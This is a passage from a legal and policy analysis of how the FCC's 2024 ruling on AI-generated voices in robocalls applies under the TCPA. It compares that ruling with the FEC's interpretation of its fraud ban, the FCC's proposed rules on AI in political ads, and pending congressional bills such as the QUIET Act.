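McIntosh also appealed to the First Amendment. That argument failed in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), where the Supreme Court removed an exception for collecting government debts but kept the ban on political robocalls to mobile phones. The FCC could still grant an exemption that the Constitution does not require. The group's stronger argument is consistency, since the FCC already lets political callers make the same three calls to a landline.

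Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, opposes the petition. She told the Associated Press that it would create "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation", and in Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026) she warned of "chaos so close to Election Day". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, saw "a huge opportunity for abuse" and expected campaigns to target voters "in deceptive ways". If the FCC granted the petition, some state and federal laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but they can be harder to enforce, as Kramer's acquittal showed.

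Rouzer called the proposed cap meaningless because so many campaigns, committees and nonprofits could each call up to the limit. This is the opponents' best practical point. If 20 groups each made the three calls allowed, a voter would receive 60 in a month. The 10-day delay in honoring requests is less worrying, because the cap would still apply to each caller during that time. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, added that an unwanted political call to a mobile phone is no less disruptive than any other unwanted call.

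The petition was still pending on October 20, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). EPIC reported no decision when it described its objections on October 30, four days before the election.

The FCC could grant the petition without reversing anything it decided in 2024. Once AI voices count as "artificial", the law's restrictions and exemptions apply to them as they do to other artificial voices. This is already the case for landlines. The FCC could set stricter conditions for AI voices than for ordinary recordings, but it would need a definition that separates the two, and it has not finalized the one it proposed in August 2024.

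### One message in five forms

A hypothetical version of the New Hampshire message can illustrate how far the ruling reaches. In this version, an AI system speaks the words in Biden's voice during each call, so there is no recording and the case depends on the word "artificial". The caller also identifies himself, offers a proper way to opt out, shows his own number and does not use an automatic dialing system.

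| Form of the message | Does the TCPA forbid it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI voice to a mobile phone, without consent | Yes | The voice is artificial, and no exemption covers political calls to mobiles |
| AI voice to a landline, without consent | Not for the first three calls in 30 days | The exemption for non-commercial calls includes artificial voices |
| AI voice to either phone, with consent | No | Consent lifts the restriction, even if the message is false |
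| Live human mimic | No | A person is speaking the words |
| Video posted online | No | Nobody has made a call |

If the FCC granted Club for Growth's petition, the TCPA would allow the mobile call on much the same terms as the landline call. Kramer's actual calls to landlines did not qualify for the exemption because their opt-out was faulty.

The human mimic would deceive voters just as well, but only one at a time. At a minute per call, he would need about 160 hours to make the 9,581 calls that went out in under an hour in January 2024. The online video has no such limit, and even if the operative texted it to voters, *Howard* suggests that courts in the Ninth Circuit would not treat it as a call made with an artificial voice if the recipient had to press play.

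## How the ruling is used in hearings and advocacy

Citations of the ruling in congressional testimony from 2024 to 2026 are hard to find, even in hearings about robocalls, despite its reputation as a precedent. The clear examples of its use are statements by two FCC commissioners, a letter from two senators, and statements from an advocacy group and two trade associations, most of them from February 2024. Some wanted other agencies to follow the FCC, and some wanted Congress to go further. None of them used the ruling to argue that new AI laws are unnecessary.

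### Agencies should use the powers they have

Starks made this argument in his statement on the ruling. After listing several AI bills then before Congress, he wrote that in the meantime "agencies that have existing authority to regulate AI should work hard" against its harmful uses. He gave two examples from outside the FCC, but neither involved applying an existing law to AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, had run a contest for tools against voice cloning. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, had asked for comments on deceptive AI in campaign ads.

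Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said in the group's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem*, "Every agency should follow suit." Senators Ben Ray Luján and Mark Kelly, both Democrats, had endorsed the ruling in a letter to Rosenworcel on February 7, 2024, the day before its release. They stressed the dangers to public safety, elections and consumers, according to Akin Gump's *Senators Advocate for FCC Action Against AI-Generated Scam Calls* (2024).

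Industry groups also supported the ruling. In *Statement on FCC AI Robocalls Ruling*, Josh Bercu of the telecom trade group USTelecom called it "an important step in the right direction." The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) backed it too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). Support was easy for the consultants because the FCC was only confirming duties that it said they already had. When the agency proposed new disclosure duties for AI calls six months later, the AAPC objected.

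Rosenworcel overstated the ruling's role in the FCC's response to the fake Biden call. In September 2024 she said the agency had relied on the TCPA's limits on artificial and prerecorded voices, according to Communications Daily (2024). The ruling did rely on those limits, but the penalties against Kramer and Lingo came from caller ID rules.

### Congress still has to act

Starks was also arguing for legislation, since he wanted agencies to act only "in the interim". Weissman said the ruling was not enough to protect elections. He thought the TCPA's voice restrictions generally do not apply to non-commercial calls, which is roughly right for landlines but wrong for mobile phones.

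Witnesses who later asked Congress for help with AI scams generally did not build on the ruling. At a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on illegal robocalls on June 4, 2025, a member complained of "voice clones and deepfakes" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2025, hearing transcript). Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America described AI as "unregulated". *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record of Ben Winters* (Winters, 2025) discusses voice cloning for several pages but does not mention that the FCC had ruled on it 16 months earlier.

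"Unregulated" is too strong a word for calls made with AI voices, but Winters was also concerned about the companies that sell the tools. He cited a Consumer Reports investigation that found weak safeguards at major voice-cloning services, one of which offered subscriptions from $5 a month. The TCPA would usually not cover a company that only sells voice-cloning software, so holding such companies legally responsible, as Winters wanted, would probably require a new statute.

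The main AI robocall bills in Congress leave the toolmakers alone. They would add disclosure duties and raise penalties for callers.

| Bill | Introduced | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Disturb Act | January 2024 | Disclosure of AI voices; double penalties for AI impersonation scams | Expired |
| QUIET Act, first version (H.R. 7123) | January 2024 | Disclosure of AI; higher penalties for AI impersonation | Expired after referral to a House subcommittee |
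| QUIET Act, second version (H.R. 1027) | February 2025 | Disclosure of AI; double maximum fines for AI impersonation | House subcommittee hearing in July 2026 |
| QUIET Act, Senate version | December 2025 | Disclosure of AI; higher penalties for AI impersonation | Pending |
| Creating Legal and Ethical AI Recordings Act (H.R. 334) | 2025 | Authority to set standards for systems that send AI-generated messages | Pending |

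AGORA, a database of AI legislation, describes the *Do Not Disturb Act* (2024), and LegiScan records the early version of the *QUIET Act* (2024). Starks was probably referring to the Do Not Disturb Act when he mentioned a robocall bill that would double penalties. Deseret News (2025) reported that Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version of the QUIET Act on December 4, 2025.

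The U.S. House of Representatives' *QUIET Act* (2025) would require anyone who uses AI to emulate a human being in a robocall or automated text to say so at the start. This would go beyond the ruling because the duty would also apply to calls that need no consent. For example, a campaign could still use an AI voice to call a landline without consent, but it would have to tell the listener.

The higher penalties look less useful. The bill would double the maximum FCC and criminal fines for callers who break the robocall law while using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud or cause harm. It would not increase the damages recipients can claim. The FCC fined Kramer far less per call than the law already allowed, so a higher limit would probably not have changed his fine. He has also refused to pay it.

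His refusal is not unusual. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) says that illegal robocallers rarely pay their fines. The FCC referred nine cases to the Justice Department for collection between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two. In testimony reported by CyberScoop, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr raised the idea of letting the agency sue to collect its own fines. This would address nonpayment more directly than doubling the fines.

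In July 2026 Kevin Rupy, a telecommunications lawyer, told a House subcommittee that the QUIET Act would burden honest businesses while criminals ignored it. He warned against "retrofitting a compliance statute" and asked for stronger enforcement instead (Rupy, 2026, *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*). He pointed out that illegal car-warranty calls fell by 80 percent within 24 hours after the FCC told phone companies to act against them. This is good evidence for blocking calls at the network, but enforcers also need a law that the caller has broken. The TCPA is such a law, and it does not require them to prove a scam.

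The Office of Rep. Eric Sorensen's *Sorensen’s Bipartisan Bill to Fight Robocall Scams Clears Key Step* (2026) presents the July hearing on the QUIET Act as progress. The full committee still had to consider the bill, and no later vote appears to have taken place.

### The FEC's interpretation of its fraud ban

Seven months after the FCC's ruling, the FEC interpreted an old election law in a similar way. The Federal Election Campaign Act's ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" prohibits candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. It also prohibits anyone from pretending to speak for a candidate or party to raise money.

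Public Citizen had asked the FEC to write a rule applying this ban to deliberately deceptive AI content. The commissioners deadlocked on its first petition in June 2023. In August, they agreed to take comments on a second one, and received more than 2,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, some commissioners doubted that they had authority over AI ads, or that this part of the law was a suitable way to regulate them.

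On September 19, 2024, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) adopted an interpretation of existing law instead of writing a new rule. The vote was five to one, with Vice Chair Ellen Weintraub against, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024). In the FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), the commissioners called the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation "technology neutral", meaning that a person could break it with AI, a forged signature or an altered document. They also said that the interpretation binds neither the public nor the FEC, which will apply the law case by case.

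The FEC's reading of its statute is at least as secure as the FCC's, since a fake voice is plainly one way to misrepresent who is speaking. But the FEC's ban covers few people. It would not have applied to Kramer's New Hampshire call unless someone proved that he had acted for a rival candidate, because he was not a candidate himself and his message did not ask for money. It is also doubtful that the ban covers an attack ad that puts invented words in an opponent's mouth but correctly names its sponsor, because the sponsor is not pretending to speak for the opponent.

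Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard, who supported the interpretation, called it "a small piece of the puzzle" in *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*. Weissman had earlier criticized the draft more harshly, accusing the FEC of preparing to "punt" on a simple request in Public Citizen's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*.

### The FCC's proposal for political ads

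The FCC also tried to use its older powers against misleading AI content in broadcasting. In July 2024 it proposed requiring radio and television stations to announce on air when a political ad contains AI-generated content, and to record this in their public files. Cable and satellite operators would have had the same duties for programming they controlled. The proposal, published on GovInfo, would not have restricted the content of the ads.

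Its main legal basis was section 303(r) of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC make rules that "public convenience, interest, or necessity requires". The agency had used this power before, for instance to stop broadcasters from running misleading contests. The agency also cited the laws on political airtime and sponsor identification. But the commissioners asked the public whether these provisions gave them enough authority and acknowledged that section 303(r) did not cover cable operators.

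Sean Cooksey, then chairman of the FEC, objected before the FCC had published the proposal. Cooksey (2024) wrote to Rosenworcel that Congress had given the FEC sole authority over disclaimers on political communications. He cited a 1988 case in which a federal appeals court stopped the Postal Service from imposing its own disclaimers on political mail. Weintraub disagreed and thought the FCC could contribute expertise in telecommunications.

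Carr, then a commissioner, dissented when the FCC adopted the proposal. In *Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements*, Carr (2024) argued that Congress had given the FCC only narrow tasks in political advertising, such as ensuring equal access to airtime, and that courts would not defer to the agency's "novel interpretation" after *Loper Bright*. He also noted that a voter might see a warning on television and then watch the same ad online without one. Representative Jay Obernolte told Rosenworcel in July 2024 that he worried people would take a missing warning to mean that an online ad was genuine, according to Communications Daily (2024).

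Cooksey's argument was serious but not conclusive, because the FCC's proposal covered candidates for state office and many issue ads, which are largely outside the FEC's remit. Carr's objection to the definition of AI-generated content was stronger. The definition included any image, audio or video that depicts a person or event and is made with "computational technology", which he thought might cover computer graphics and even image cropping. Communications Daily's *Broadcasters Want AI Political Ad Rules Shelved* (2024) reports that broadcasters raised both the legal and practical problems.

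The commissioners split three to two along party lines on the proposed rule for AI in political ads, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Approves AI Political Ads NPRM on 3-2 Party Line Vote* (2024). No final rule appears to have followed, and one became unlikely when Carr, who had opposed the proposal, became chairman in January 2025. But he had joined the unanimous vote on AI voices in February 2024, so he did not object to applying existing law to AI in general.

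### Why robocalls were the easy case

The three attempts differ in how much the agency had to establish before it could use the law.

| | FCC ruling on AI voices | FEC interpretation | FCC proposal on political ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words it relied on | "Artificial or prerecorded voice" | "Fraudulently misrepresent" | "Public convenience, interest, or necessity" |
| Jurisdiction | Clear | Clear, but over few people | Disputed |
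| Need to prove deception | No | Yes | No |
| Remedies | Private damages, state lawsuits and FCC fines | FEC enforcement, case by case | None without a new rule |
| Opposition | None on record | One commissioner voted against | Two FCC commissioners, the FEC chairman, four senators and broadcasters |

Congress helped the FCC by leaving "artificial" undefined. The same law defines an automatic dialing system more precisely, as equipment that uses "a random or sequential number generator", and in 2021 the Supreme Court read that definition narrowly. Rosenworcel told CyberScoop that the decision "froze the definition of the technology in 1991". Callers could escape the restriction on automatic dialing systems by changing their equipment, but a voice from a better speech generator is still artificial. Because the word covers synthetic speech of any kind, the FCC didn't need to define AI in its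 ruling. It did need a definition when it proposed disclosures for political ads.

The TCPA also regulates an easily identified act, placing a call with a particular kind of voice, whether or not the message is false. The FTC has much wider jurisdiction under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In April 2023 the agency's then chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". But a deception case is harder to prove, because the FTC must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. Section 5 is also a poor fit for a political deepfake like Kramer's because it focuses on commerce.

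The law also already provided remedies, so once AI voices counted as artificial, recipients could sue without waiting for the FCC. The lack of opposition allowed the FCC to finish quickly, but it does not make the FCC's reading of the law correct. Club for Growth's 2026 petition shows that political callers object to the consent requirement, though the group asked for an exemption and did not dispute the definition.

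### The claim that existing law is enough

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, came closest to making this claim, but it was discussing the FEC. It praised the FEC's approach for focusing on prohibited activities rather than the tools people use. That is a good reason to prefer laws that don't single out AI, but it does not show that existing laws cover enough.

The FCC's ruling is weak support for the broader claim that existing law can be applied to AI, because the conditions that made the ruling possible are uncommon. The FEC had a clear ban and still could not cover an independent operative who impersonates a candidate without asking for money. The FCC's proposal for political ads never became a rule, amid disputes over the agency's authority. Even for phone calls, the ruling does not require callers to disclose an AI voice, and since *McLaughlin* trial judges need not accept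 its definition, a question that a statute would settle.

Defenders of existing law can reply that these are not really problems with AI. Winters told Congress about the engineering firm Arup, which lost about $25 million after criminals used deepfakes of its executives in a video meeting. The TCPA may not cover video meetings, but stealing money by impersonation is fraud whether the criminal uses software or a disguise. Someone could also exploit the gap in the FEC's law by using a human impressionist instead of an AI clone. On this view, Congress should close the gap by banning the impersonation, without mentioning AI in the law.

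This is sensible advice about how to write a law, and it would avoid the trouble the FCC had in defining AI-generated content. But it is inconsistent with the claim that existing law is enough, because Congress would still have to pass something. It also gives too little weight to the fact that a cloned voice can reach thousands of people much more cheaply and quickly than a live mimic can. Congress could account for this without defining AI, for example by requiring callers to disclose any "artificial voice", the phrase it used in 1991.

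The ruling seems to have played little part in the dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws. In June 2025 Representative Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on House Energy and Commerce, warned that a Republican budget bill and "AI loopholes" were undermining the fight against scams (Office of Rep. Frank Pallone, *Pallone Pushes for Stronger Consumer Protections from Robocalls, Robotexts*, 2025). The House-passed version of the bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, which the Senate later removed. Supporters of such a moratorium could cite the ruling as evidence that federal law already covers some AI harms. Opponents could answer that the TCPA relies on state attorneys general to help enforce it and lets states set stricter rules for artificial-voice calls within their borders.
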